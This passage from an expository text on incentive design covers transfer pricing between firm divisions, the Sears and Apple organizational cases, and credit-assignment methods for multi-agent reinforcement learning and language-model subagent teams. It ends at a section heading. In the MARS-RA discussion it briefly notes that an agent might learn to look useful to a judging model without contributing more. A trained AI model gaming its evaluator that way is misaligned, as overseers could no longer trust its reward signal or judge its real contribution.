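At a price of 20, the buyer orders 35 units and earns the firm's entire profit of 1,225. Its own-unit reward has become a firm-wide reward, much as in the Groves scheme. But the supplier's profit is now zero, however well it works. If it cuts the component's cost to 15 and the price falls to match, its manager gains nothing from the improvement. Headquarters also can't use the supplier's profit to judge the manager.

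Headquarters could hold the price at 20 for a year, so that a supplier that cut its cost to 15 would earn 175. The firm would earn 1,400, only 6.25 less than if the price had fallen at once. But a manager who expects next year's price to follow the cost down has less reason to cut the cost. The buyer could also pay a fixed annual charge of, say, 600 on top of the 20 per unit. This would not affect its orders, but most of the supplier's profit would then come from a charge set by headquarters.

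A higher incentive weight on the buyer's profit would also lower the supplier's price. With a weight of 0.5, the supplier would charge about 43 and the firm would earn about 1,089, which recovers more than half of the loss. With a weight of 1, the supplier would set the price at 20 without being instructed to.

### Prices based on cost, the market or negotiation

According to Baldenius, Hirshleifer's rule has limited practical use because headquarters rarely knows the marginal cost of each product. Firms therefore use other methods, most of which Baldenius and Reichelstein (2006) classify as cost-based, market-based or negotiated.

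A cost-based price usually relies on a standard cost set in advance, because headquarters finds actual costs hard to verify. The supplying division often sets or influences the standard, and so has a reason to inflate it. In the example, the division would report a cost of 55, and double marginalization would return.

A market price is harder to manipulate if many outsiders trade the same component. Suppose outsiders would pay 40 per unit and the supplying division can make only 50 units. Each unit that the buying division takes then replaces an outside sale, so the right internal price is 40. The buyer orders 25 units, outsiders buy the other 25, and the firm earns 1,625. At an internal price of 20, the buyer would take 35 units and the firm would earn 1,525. The supplier's profit is also informative here, because it depends on a price that neither division controls.

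Firms often make a component themselves because few outsiders sell anything like it. If the supplying division has some power over its outside price, that price includes a margin, and Baldenius finds that an internal discount often helps. Discounts work especially well when the division's capacity is short, but they can lower the firm's profit when capacity is plentiful. One likely reason is that the division raises its outside price to recover the discount and loses outside customers.

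If the two managers know each other's costs and revenues, they can negotiate a transfer of 35 components at 37.50 each, which gives the firm its full profit of 1,225 and each division half of it. They must agree on the quantity as well as the price, because a buyer free to choose the quantity at 37.50 would order only 26.25.

The method also affects whether divisions invest. Suppose one machine would cut the supplier's unit cost from 20 to 10, and another would cut the buyer's finishing cost from 10 to zero. At the best quantity, either machine alone would raise the firm's profit by 375, before the machine's cost. The table shows how much of that gain each division would keep if the price could change after the investment.

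| How the firm sets the price | Firm's profit before investment | Supplier's gain from its machine | Buyer's gain from its machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| True marginal cost | 1,225 | 0 | 375 |
| Cost reported by the supplier | 918.75 | 187.50 | 93.75 |
| Negotiation, equal split | 1,225 | 187.50 | 187.50 |

If each machine costs 150, both are worth buying. Under negotiation, either division would buy its own machine. With a reported cost, the buying division would not, because the supplier would respond by raising its price from 55 to 60. If a machine costs 250, neither division would buy one under negotiation, although the firm would gain 125. This is the *holdup problem*, in which a division that expects to share the gain from an investment, but not its cost, invests too little.

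Baldenius concludes that negotiation often does better than cost-based pricing despite holdup, because the negotiated price reflects both divisions' information. This comparison assumes that the two divisions know each other's figures but headquarters does not, which he finds odd because headquarters designs the accounts. When each manager has private information, some worthwhile trades fail under negotiation too, but it still often does better than cost-based pricing. Secrecy can even help, because a supplier that is unsure how much the buyer has gained from a machine has to be careful about raising the price it charges.

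He advises giving more bargaining power to the division with more private information and better opportunities to invest, though these may be different divisions. The model also covers only a single transaction. Divisions that trade every year can punish a partner that takes advantage of them, so holdup is probably less serious between such divisions.

### What surveys of firms show

Firms generally don't set transfer prices at marginal cost. Some form of average cost is more common, as Bonin (1978) reports of both Western corporations and socialist planned economies in *On the manipulation of transfer prices in a static environment*. The example suggests why firms tolerate this. Suppose the supplier also has fixed costs of 350 and charges its average cost. The price settles at about 32, the buyer orders about 29 units, and the firm loses about 37, or 3% of the 1,225 it could earn before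 fixed costs. In return, the supplier covers its costs and headquarters can use figures that its accountants already produce. The loss grows with the square of the shortfall in sales, so a moderate markup reduces profit much less than the supplier's preferred price of 55.

Division managers' pay depends mainly on divisional measures, according to Baldenius, who cites three works, including Robert Eccles's 1985 interview study. A change in the transfer price can therefore move pay from one manager to another even if the firm earns no more. The magazine CFO reported that product managers' rewards at Hewlett-Packard depended on margins that the transfer-pricing system created. The finance chief of one of the company's businesses complained that managers got "caught up in negotiations with each other".

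A 2008 Ernst & Young survey, which Baldenius also cites, found that multinational companies mostly used market-based prices for goods and financing, and cost plus a markup for services. However, companies cannot use negotiated prices in their tax reports, so a survey of tax practice would miss many of the prices that managers negotiate with each other.

Taxes give a firm another reason to depart from the price that leads to the best decisions. In an example from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004), Ford might set a low price on engines it ships from Germany to Mexico, so that more of its profit appears where taxes are lower. The German managers would then look less profitable than they are. *Integrating Managerial and Tax Objectives in Transfer Pricing* (Baldenius, Melumad and Reichelstein, 2003) studies firms that avoid this by keeping one price for the tax authorities and another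 for managers.

Surveys of transfer pricing can be small, partly because companies regard the subject as sensitive. Mehafdi (1990) obtained data from 33 companies and visited five of them for interviews. Another survey, described in the Journal of Accountancy, asked general managers of divisions in China how much freedom they had over transfer prices and how fair and effective they thought the pricing was. Managers' opinions are useful evidence about conflict, but a manager may call a price effective because it favours their division.

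### Couplings that prices miss

Transfer prices work best for things that one unit supplies to another and both can count, such as components, warehouse space or hours of repair work. Many couplings involve no such transaction. Suppose ten units share a brand, and one saves 4 by using cheaper materials, but customers then trust the brand less and each of the other nine units loses 1 in profit. The firm loses 5 overall, but there is no transaction to price. Headquarters could charge the unit 9, but it would first have to measure a loss that may appear years later and have several causes.

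Compatible design poses a different problem. Suppose a phone division and a headset division would both gain from a new connector, but only if both adopt it. The price of a headset won't get them to switch together. The managers could agree to switch and compensate whichever division pays more to do so, but someone must first work out that the new combination is worth having.

Even a perfect price for every side effect would not solve that problem, because it would turn own-unit rewards into firm-wide ones, and the firm would get stuck in the same places as it does under firm-wide rewards. In Case 1 from the first section, unit A would refuse to switch if it had to pay for unit B's loss, and the firm would never discover the best combination. In Case 2, the same payment would rightly prevent the switch.

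Firms can supplement transfer prices with non-financial performance measures. Baldenius shows that adding such measures to a manager's contract can improve both trade and investment between divisions, and cites a 2007 study by Bouwens and van Lent in which firms used them more when their divisions had to cooperate more. Firms can also take a decision away from the units, for example by setting a common quality standard.

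### Sears after its division into units

In January 2008 the American retailer Sears Holdings, which had about 3,800 Sears and Kmart stores, announced that it would reorganize into five types of business unit. Operating units would run lines such as appliances and clothing, while others would manage support functions, brands, online sales and property. Each unit would have its own internal profit and loss statement. The chairman, Edward Lampert, expected this to speed up decisions and make responsibility clearer, and predicted that stronger units would be "better able to support each other".

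The new boundaries separated many coupled decisions. The sale of a refrigerator from Sears's own Kenmore brand could depend on the appliance unit, the brand unit, and the support units that ran the stores and the marketing. Harvard's *Sears*, a student's account that draws partly on press reports, reports that some divisions cut their sales staff's hours and assumed that other departments' staff would fill the gap. It also reports that the appliance unit gave Kenmore worse space than outside brands that charged the unit less.

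Transfer pricing can explain the treatment of Kenmore. Suppose a Kenmore refrigerator earns the company 100, of which 60 goes to the brand unit and 40 to the appliance unit, while an outside brand's refrigerator earns the appliance unit 55. If the appliance unit gives the space to the outside brand, it gains 15 on each sale that switches from Kenmore, but the company loses 45. The cuts in staff hours are closer to free riding, since a department that relied on its neighbour's staff apparently paid nothing for their help.

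Executives' pay, however, depended at least partly on company results. Sears's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2010) describes annual bonuses based on company earnings and, in some cases, unit results, and three-year awards based on company earnings alone. Under the Sears Holdings bonus plan for 2012, the chief executive and finance chief had only a company-wide goal, while other senior executives had both company and unit goals. If the account of the units' behaviour is right, either the mixed goals put too little weight on company results to prevent that behaviour, or the managers responsible had narrower goals than the executives in the filings.

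Harvard's account says that revenue fell by almost 40% after 2008 because of the new operating model. But the Daily Herald reported in January 2008 that sales at established stores had already declined in every quarter since Lampert combined Sears and Kmart in 2005. Steve Hoch, a marketing professor, told Fortune (2011) that Lampert had also raised prices and reduced spending. Hoch thought the mistake was to treat the two chains as property investments instead of retailers that needed to grow.

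The early results also looked better than the later ones. In the quarter that ended in January 2010, two years after the announcement, Sears Holdings reported operating income of $749 million, up from $325 million a year earlier. The rise came partly from a higher gross margin, while the Sears stores sold fewer appliances and electronics. This pattern could reflect double marginalization, which raises prices and reduces sales, or a chairman's desire for higher margins throughout the company, and company-wide figures are not enough to distinguish the two.

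### Apple's single profit account

Apple grew with almost the opposite arrangement. According to Lashinsky's *How Apple works* (2011), only the finance chief was responsible for profit and loss, and everyone else worked in a function such as design or retail. The head of the online store had no authority over the photographs on it, because a graphic arts department handled images for the whole company. The head of retail did not control the stock in his shops. Apple thus gave decisions about its shared image to one department. Sears's plan, by contrast, went against other retailers' efforts to present a cohesive image, analysts told the Daily Herald.

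Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, said that Sony had too many divisions to create the iPod. A music player needs hardware, software and an online shop that fit together, and a division that sold only one of these might well have protected its own profit. But Jobs had an interest in praising his own company's structure, and his remark does not show that Sony's divisions stopped it from creating such a product.

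Apple still made a "directly responsible individual" accountable for every task. When the e-mail service MobileMe failed in 2008, Jobs replaced the executive in charge in front of the team. Such accountability needs a head who can judge work without a profit figure. Jobs and his executive team reviewed every product in development each Monday, so Apple resembled the simulated firms that combined firm-wide rewards with a reviewing head.

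Apple's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) shows that its top executives' cash bonuses for 2025 gave equal weight to company-wide sales and operating income. An executive on the standard terms had a salary of $1 million, a target bonus of $2 million and a target share award of $20 million, so about 96% of target pay depended on company results or the share price. The figures do not show what Apple rewards below its most senior executives.

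Apple's success has other possible causes. Colvin (2017), in *3 Lessons From Apple On Making Perfect Products*, found that the company still had a single profit account six years after Lashinsky's article, and thought it reduced turf battles. He also credited Apple's small product line and its putting one person in charge of fitting each product's hardware, software and packaging together. A company with few products can more easily do without separate accounts, because its leaders can review each product themselves. Lashinsky left open whether Apple's methods could work without Jobs. Apple kept growing after his death in 2011, which makes it less likely that everything depended on him but does not show how much the single account contributed.

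Sears and Apple differed in their industries, leaders, products and finances as well as in their profit accounts, and people wrote about them because one had failed and the other had succeeded. Other large companies used divisions at the same time. Lashinsky, quoted by Gruber (2013), gives the example of General Electric, whose aircraft and medical divisions were "like companies unto themselves". Engines and medical scanners do not have to work together the way a phone and its software do, so a single profit account would probably have made those divisions harder to judge and prevented few conflicts.

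## Artificial learning agents: a reward's alignment against its learnability

Nobody can rerun Sears's divided years with a single profit account, but researchers who train artificial agents can repeat a trial and change only the reward. They use *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and comes to favour the actions that brought higher rewards. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) defines *credit assignment* as measuring an action's influence on future rewards, which requires separating skill from luck. In a group, an agent's luck includes whatever the other agents did. If a team of robot footballers scores, a shared reward gives as much credit to a robot that was facing the wrong way as to the one that made the last pass, so the first robot may learn to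 face the wrong way. Separate rewards avoid this confusion but can lead agents to harm one another, so designers of artificial agents face the same choice as firms.

### Two properties of a reward

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, gave both sides of this choice exact definitions. Let G(z) be the performance of the whole when the agents act as in z, and let gᵢ(z) be agent i's reward. Take any two situations, z and z′, that differ only in what agent i does. The rewards are *factored* if, for every agent and every such pair,

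gᵢ(z) ≥ gᵢ(z′) exactly when G(z) ≥ G(z′)

*Learnability* is a ratio:

learnability of gᵢ = ‖∇ᵢ gᵢ‖ / ‖∇₋ᵢ gᵢ‖

The numerator measures how fast the reward changes with agent i's own behaviour, and the denominator measures how fast it changes with the other agents' behaviour. The double bars combine several rates of change into one number, the square root of the sum of their squares.

A firm-wide reward is always factored, because gᵢ equals G. For other rewards, one can count how often gᵢ and G move in the same direction. Each two-unit firm from the first section allows four comparisons, two in which A switches and two in which B does. Own-unit rewards move in the same direction as firm performance in two of the four comparisons in Case 1, none in Case 2 and all four in Case 3.

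A higher alignment score does not always mean better firm performance. In Case 1, own-unit rewards agree with firm performance only half the time, yet they raise it from .60 to .75, while fully factored firm-wide rewards leave it at .60. The definition of a factored reward compares situations in which one agent acts differently, and Wolpert and colleagues note that it does not cover changes by several agents at once. A factored reward therefore rules out Case 2's decline but doesn't guarantee the best combination of decisions.

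They also reject the weaker condition that any change which improves every agent's reward must improve the whole system's performance. Own-unit rewards that add up to total performance always meet this condition, but it gives no protection in Case 2, where each harmful step benefits only the unit that takes it.

### How much noise a shared reward contains

Suppose 100 agents each choose at random between two actions, one that adds 1 to a shared total and one that adds nothing. An agent's own choice makes the total vary with a standard deviation of .5, and the other 99 choices together make it vary with a standard deviation of .5 × √99, or about 5. The learnability of the shared reward is the ratio of the first to the second, which is 1/√99, or about .10.

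An agent has to average over many trials to find out which of its two actions is better. If it waits until the difference between the two actions' average rewards is twice its standard error, it needs about 200 trials of each action. In a group of ten, it would need 18. The number of trials grows in proportion to the number of agents. An agent with an own-unit reward would need one trial of each action, whatever the size of the group.

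A cleverer way of learning helps only so much, as Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, prove by counting. If each of n agents has one right action out of two, there are 2ⁿ possible answers. One trial produces a total with only n + 1 possible values, so m trials can distinguish at most (n + 1)^m cases. For any method that learns only from the total, there is a problem of this simple kind on which it needs at least

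m = (0.32n + log ¼) / log(n + 1)

trials to come close to the best result. For 100 agents that is only seven trials, because the bound allows for a central program that plans everyone's experiments. For 100,000 traffic lights that complete one trial a day, it is about 2,800 days. (Bagnell and Ng write of the order of 100,000 days, which leaves out the logarithm and the factor of 0.32.)

If the learner can see each agent's own result, and each agent directly influences only a few neighbours, the number of trials sufficient for learning grows only with the logarithm of n, the number of agents. In Bagnell and Ng's method, a central program records every agent's result, estimates how the whole system works and then looks for the actions that are best for the system, rather than rewarding each agent for its own result. A firm using this approach would keep separate accounts for its units but choose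 the actions that are best for the whole firm.

They also tested pure own-unit rewards in a simulated ring of computers, where one machine's failure makes its neighbours more likely to fail and the agents decide which machines to restart. Agents that learned from their own rewards improved much faster than those that learned from the global reward, but they were not guaranteed to reach the best joint behaviour.

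### The difference reward

The *difference reward* removes noise without giving up alignment. It compares what happened with what would have happened had agent i taken a fixed default action c and everyone else acted as they did:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z with agent i's action replaced by c)

The second term does not depend on what agent i does. If the agent compares two actions, a and b, while the others' actions stay the same, that term cancels:

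Dᵢ(a) − Dᵢ(b) = G(a) − G(b)

An action therefore changes the difference reward by the same amount as it changes the performance of the whole. The Groves scheme aligns managers' pay in the same way.

The subtraction also removes much of the noise. In the group of 100, the other 99 contributions appear in both terms and cancel, so if the default adds nothing, each agent's reward is exactly what it added. When decisions are coupled, the contributions cancel only partially, because what agent i adds depends on the others. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* states that a collective cannot in general be factored and also have infinite learnability for all its agents.

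The table shows the difference reward for a switch in Case 1, with 0 as each unit's default.

| Unit that switches | The other unit is at 0 | The other unit is at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | −.10 | +.20 |
| B | −.05 | +.25 |

From (0,0), A's switch scores −.10 and B's scores −.05, so neither unit switches and the firm stays at .60. The difference reward removes the noise but keeps the local peak that units escaped under own-unit rewards. It also does not solve Case 3, because two units that decide simultaneously still both switch.

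Learning agents start by trying actions at random, which gives them one advantage over the simulated managers in earlier sections. If both units in Case 1 do so, A's switch scores −.10 in half the trials and +.20 in the other half, an average of +.05. B's averages +.10. Both units therefore learn to switch, and the firm reaches .75. In Case 2, a switch averages −.15 for either unit, so both correctly learn to stay where they are. A firm-wide reward gives the same averages with more noise. But random exploration soon stops working as groups grow. If ten agents all have to switch together, random choices produce that combination on average once in 1,024 trials.

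### The crowded bar

Wolpert and colleagues tested the idea on a version of the El Farol bar problem, a standard congestion puzzle. Each week, 168 agents choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. The value of a night with x visitors is x·e^(−x/6), which is highest at six visitors and almost nothing when the bar is packed. Each agent estimates its reward for each night, updates the estimate after every visit and mostly chooses nights with high estimates. The researchers compared three rewards over 50 runs: the total value of the week, an equal share of the value of the agent's own night, and the difference reward, with staying away as the default action.

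There are four times as many agents as the bar can comfortably hold. The best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the remaining 132 together on the seventh. Agents rewarded with their own shares, which are an own-unit reward, don't keep to that arrangement. An agent that leaves the packed night for one with six visitors raises its own share from nearly zero to .31, but lowers the total by .03 because seven visitors are slightly too many. Its difference reward for the move is −.03, so an agent given that reward stays on the packed night.

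| Reward | Value in a typical late week | Weeks to converge, seven equal nights | Weeks to converge, only one night counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 13.05 | about 200 | 250 |
| Total value | 6.01 | 6,500 | 1,250 |
| Own share | 3.25 | never | never |

The late week is week 2,000, with all nights counting equally. Agents rewarded for the total eventually reached the best arrangement, but they took five times as long as agents with difference rewards when only one night counted, and more than 30 times as long when all seven did. Wolpert and colleagues calculate that the difference reward is about 11 times as learnable as the total. The total worked well with few agents but became less useful as the group grew, while the difference reward remained almost as effective. Agents rewarded with shares did worse over time because they learned to spread evenly across seven overcrowded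 nights.

The difference reward also requires less communication here. An agent can calculate it from the attendance on its own night, whereas the total requires the attendance on all seven. But calculating the difference reward requires the formula for a night's value. To use a similar reward, a company would have to know how its profit depends on each division's choices, which is usually what it is trying to find out.

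Difference rewards suit the bar problem because each agent's effect is small and immediately visible. The same is true for simulated rovers that explore separate sites. Suppose one site is worth 10 and another 6, one rover is enough to observe either, and two rovers are both at the first. Each has a difference reward of 0, since the other would observe the site anyway, and either could earn 6 by moving. Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer report in *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems* that difference rewards do extremely well in such loosely coupled problems, citing studies that include Tumer and Agogino (2007) on air traffic flow.

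Designers can speed up learning further if they know something about the task. In *potential-based shaping*, they score each state by how promising it looks, and an agent gains the difference when it moves to a better state and loses it when it moves back. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, found that in the best cases, agents given both shaping and difference rewards learned 23.8 times faster than agents given difference rewards alone, or reached results 196% better. These gains depend on the designers' scores being good.

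### When one agent alone achieves nothing

Difference rewards fail to guide learning when several agents must act together to produce anything. Suppose a site is worth 6, but only if three rovers observe it at the same time. When the first rover arrives, the team earns nothing, and it would also earn nothing without that rover. The rover's difference reward is therefore 0, the same as if it had gone somewhere worthless. The second rover also gets 0. If a third happens to arrive while they are there, each rover gets a difference reward of 6, and only then can they learn that the site is valuable.

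That may take a long time. If each of 12 rovers has a 5% chance of being at the site at a given moment, three or more are there about 2% of the time, and six or more about once in 90,000 moments.

Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), in *D++*, proposed to reward an agent for what it would achieve with partners it does not have. The calculation adds n imaginary copies of the agent and divides the gain among them:

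D⁺⁺ᵢ(n) = [G(z with n copies of agent i added) − G(z)] / n

The program first compares the ordinary difference reward with D++ computed with all the partners the task could require. If the difference reward is at least as large, the agent receives it. Otherwise the program adds copies one at a time until the reward rises. The rewards for the site that needs three rovers are as follows.

| Rovers at the site | Team's result | Difference reward | Reward under D++ |
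|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A lone rover needs two imaginary partners and receives a reward of 6/2 = 3. Once a second rover arrives, one imaginary partner is enough, so each rover receives 6. The rewards therefore encourage the rovers to gather before the team has earned anything.

In simulations with 12 robots and ten sites, where each site needed either three or six observers, D++ did better than both the shared reward and the difference reward. The robots' controllers were small neural networks, which the researchers improved by mutating them and keeping the best performers.

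D++ gives up strict alignment to provide this signal, since a rover waiting alone receives 3 although the team has earned nothing. This misalignment can help or hurt the team. Suppose three rovers have settled at the site worth 6, and another site that also needs three observers is worth 20. Under difference rewards no rover leaves, because the team would lose 6. Under D++, a rover that goes to the richer site alone receives 20/2 = 10, so it leaves and the team's result drops to 0. A second rover then receives 20 for joining it, the third follows, and the team earns 20. As in Case 1, the group reaches a better result because a misaligned reward led it to accept a worse one first.

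But if the richer site needs four observers and there are only three rovers, the first to leave still receives 20/3, or about 6.7, which is more than 6. The other two follow. All three then wait at a site they can never observe, each receiving a reward of 20 because an imaginary fourth rover would complete the observation, while the team earns nothing. A designer who uses D++ should therefore make sure that the imaginary partners could actually arrive.

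The copies also have to be useful partners. Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer simulated 18 rovers of three types and ten sites that each needed particular types of rover. Standard D++ failed to teach coordination because a copy has the same type as the original. Choosing the imaginary partners' types at random worked fairly well, and learning from experience which types brought a reward worked over 40% better. With more than nine types, standard D++ achieved almost nothing. Rahmattalabi and colleagues had earlier reported good results for D++ with mixed types of robot, so its performance seems to depend on details of the task or of how the program chooses the copies.

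Calculating D++ requires knowing what the team would earn in situations that have never occurred. Dixit, Airiau and Tumer (2020), in *Gaussian Processes as Multiagent Reward Models*, replaced the formula for the team's reward with an estimate that agents update as they learn, and added a bonus where the estimate was uncertain. The bonus encourages agents to try untested combinations, and it fades once experience shows that a combination is poor. The method worked with sites that needed up to nine rovers. Where rovers could get stuck at a local optimum, it outperformed methods that used the true formula, presumably because those methods did not reward trying something uncertain.

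Designers thus have good reasons to give agents a reward other than the team's, even when they know the team's reward exactly. In *Optimal Rewards in Multiagent Teams*, Liu, Singh and colleagues treat the choice of reward as a problem in its own right. They look for individual rewards that make the team perform better than it would if every agent pursued the team's reward.

### Learning the comparison: COMA

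Later methods let a program estimate what the difference reward calculates from a formula. Counterfactual Multiagent Policy Gradients, or COMA, trains a central *critic*, a neural network that sees every agent's action and predicts the total reward that will follow. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes how COMA then scores each agent's action against that agent's own average:

score = critic's value of the actions taken − average of the critic's values over agent i's possible actions, with the others' actions fixed

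The average weights each action by how often the agent currently chooses it. In Case 1, suppose B has switched and A switches half the time. If A switches, its score is .75 − (.75 + .55)/2 = +.10, and if it doesn't, its score is −.10. The average does not depend on which action A took, so the scores rank A's actions as firm performance does. Nobody has to choose a default action or rerun a simulation with it.

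But the critic has to learn, and its predictions may be wrong for combinations of actions it has rarely seen. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 such combinations. An agent that follows a mistaken critic can learn to harm the group while its own score rises. Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer say that methods with central critics fail to scale to large numbers of agents and actions.

Averaging over every possible action is also awkward when actions vary continuously, as steering angles do. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) returns to a single default action, drawn at random from the agent's past actions. The default that the agent's action is compared with therefore improves as the agent does, for example from wild swerves to sensible steering angles.

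### Splitting the total into separate scores

*Value decomposition* divides the shared reward among the agents. Each agent has its own network to score its actions, and training adjusts all the networks together so that their scores add up as closely as possible to the team's results. Each agent then picks the action its own network scores highest, and needs the other agents' scores only during training.

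Separate scores cannot fully describe coupled decisions. Suppose the agents have tried all four combinations equally often. In Case 1, the best-fitting scores are +.05 for A's switch and +.10 for B's, so both switch and the firm reaches .75. In Case 3, they are −.10 for both switches, so the units stay at (0,0) and earn .50, although either could raise the total to .70 by switching alone. A's switch adds .20 if B stays and subtracts .40 if B switches too, and no single score can represent both effects.

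QMIX, a later version, allows any formula in which the total rises with every agent's score. That fits more problems, but it doesn't solve Case 3, because each agent's preferred action still can't depend on what another agent is choosing at the same moment. The units may still solve Case 3 if they keep experimenting, because random differences in their experience can lead one unit to switch first.

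### Shapley credit

A third approach comes from cooperative game theory. An agent's *Shapley value* is what it contributes, averaged over every order in which the agents could join. In Case 1, A's switch adds −.10 if A goes first and +.20 if it follows B, so A's credit for the move to (1,1) is .05. B's switch adds −.05 if B goes first and +.25 if it follows A, so B's credit is .10. The two credits sum to .15, the firm's gain from the move. Their difference rewards at (1,1) are .20 and .25, which sum to .45, three times that gain.

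Dividing exactly what the group gained can spoil the alignment, though it looks fair and would satisfy Holmstrom's balanced budget. Suppose A's switch lowered the firm's performance by .30 when made alone but raised it by .20 once B had switched. With B already at 1, A's Shapley credit for switching would be the average of −.30 and +.20, or −.05, so A would refuse a switch that raised performance by .20. Artificial agents' rewards are numbers in a program and don't have to add up to the group's gain, which removes the main reason for accepting this fault. A firm cannot ignore the total so easily, because it pays bonuses out of its profit.

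The calculation of an exact Shapley value also grows quickly with the number of agents, because it requires the group's result for every subset of them. Twenty agents form more than a million subsets. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), which deals with language-model agents, avoids evaluating every subset by removing one agent at a time.

*MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates each agent's contribution from judgements instead of calculating it directly. A large model that can process both images and text compares two agents and picks the one that contributed more. A program combines many comparisons into a contribution score for each agent and uses the scores to shape the rewards. Twenty agents form only 190 pairs, and the comparisons need no formula for the team's performance. Wang and colleagues use Shapley values as a reference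 for interpreting the scores, and report that the method led agents to cooperate effectively on several kinds of task. However, the quality of the rewards depends on the model's judgement, and an agent might learn to look useful to the model without contributing more. A firm runs the same risk if it ranks its managers by asking their superior who contributed more.

### Groups, sequences and time

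Work in 2025 and 2026 also extends credit assignment to situations where credit should not go to a single action by a single agent. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the team's reward as a sum of parts, each of which requires a particular group of k agents to cooperate, and assigns credit separately for each group size. A rover could then receive credit for a site it observed alone and for its share in a site that needed three rovers. This describes coupled work better than one score per agent does, but a group that has never succeeded still has no reward to divide.

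Rewarding a team only after many steps adds to the noise. If ten agents each take 50 actions before the team receives a single reward, that reward reflects 500 actions. If all the actions matter equally and independently, the other 499 together make the reward vary about 22 times as much as any one action does. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore treats who contributed and when as one problem. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) divides the return among time steps instead of agents, so that the credits add up to the difference between the actual return and a baseline.

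When agents work in sequence, much of each agent's contribution appears in the others' results. An agent that saves itself one minute but delays the next agent by three sets the team back by two. *COSAC* (2026) gives each agent credit for its direct contribution and for its effect on the agents that come after it, and updates the agents from first to last. It needs no critic, and its introduction describes critics as hardly feasible for large systems. A firm whose design department hands its work to manufacturing has the same kind of sequence, and a bonus for finishing designs on time would leave out the design department's effect on manufacturing.

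### Counting only the agents concerned

Several of these methods start with a shared reward and then try to estimate each agent's contribution to it. If designers know which agents affect which others, they can leave irrelevant results out of each agent's reward from the start.

Suppose each of 100 agents affects its own result and those of four neighbours, and every result also varies independently for other reasons. Under the firm-wide reward, the other 99 results add variation with a standard deviation about ten times that of the agent's own result. If the reward counts only the agent's own result and its neighbours', the four neighbours' results add only twice as much, because √4 = 2. This narrower reward is still factored, since the 95 results it omits do not depend on what the agent does. Its incentive weight is 1 on the units the agent affects and 0 on the rest, whereas a company-wide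 bonus puts the same weight on every unit.

*Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) builds rewards from the bottom up by combining agents' local rewards with a graph of which agents depend on which. The Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Multi-Agent Planning* project tries to split large problems into decoupled parts that each involve only some of the agents. In *Locality Matters*, Zohar, Mannor and Tennenholtz use similar knowledge of how agents depend on each other to make value decomposition work in larger environments, where they say learning would otherwise often take too long to be feasible.

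Like a firm's decomposition, these methods depend on a correct map of the couplings. A needless link adds some noise, which more trials can average out. A missing link is worse because an agent can then harm a neighbour without losing reward, and no number of trials will correct that. Even with a perfect map, the agents have a factored reward, so each still has a reason to stay at a local peak once they have settled there.

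## Language-model subagents trained on shared or separate rewards

A language model can work on a task as several agents. A lead agent divides the task, gives each part to a subagent and combines the results. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), the lead gives each new subagent a goal, selected background information, a set of tools and a budget, and the subagent returns a result when it finishes. Subagents working in parallel can finish sooner than one agent doing every part in turn, but their choices may not fit together. If one subagent builds a shop's web page and another builds its database, the page's code may use the name "price" for a value that the database stores as "cost". *Joint coherence* is the degree to which units' choices fit together instead of undoing one another.

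Most of the systems below learn by some version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely. An attempt's *advantage* measures how much better it was:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of four attempts earn 1 and two earn 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the successful attempts get +1 and the others get −1. With a single agent, each attempt's number applies to everything the agent wrote in that attempt. The designer of a team must also decide whose results each agent's reward depends on and which agents to train.

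### One outcome reward for all agents

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organization. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, which are copies with different instructions. They share files and a message board. The training program adds up everything the organization earns and gives every agent the same advantage, without estimating each agent's contribution. The main exception is small penalties for faulty tool use.

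A shared reward alone does not favour speed, because slow and fast teams earn the same for the same result. Zarov and colleagues therefore set a deadline and counted only what the organization had earned by then. The deadline was two hours at the start of training and just over five at the end. Organizations also lost reward if they hired fewer specialists than their budget allowed.

Because a shared reward has low learnability in a large group, each update needed many attempts, initially 3,200 (200 groups of 16) and later up to 14,400. Zarov and colleagues doubt that the method would scale on its own to hundreds of agents.

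After 200 updates, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. With the trained model, an organization that could hire eight specialists scored an average of 3.6 points higher than a single agent. The same arrangement lowered the scores of two other models that had not trained in it by 2.7 and 5.2 points. A shared reward can be enough to train a useful team, but the experiment trained no organization on separate rewards, so it can't show which reward is better.

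Multi-Agent GRPO (MAGRPO) also uses a shared reward. According to *History Matters* (2026), it trains agents together on group-level feedback in writing and coding tasks. *MAS-OPD* (2026) uses MAGRPO as a baseline, with no rewards for individual roles and a separate model for each role. Sharing a reward and sharing a model are therefore independent choices, although both can affect how well agents specialize. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), a searcher and a generator did slightly better early in training with a shared model, but better in the end with separate models.

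### Idle agents

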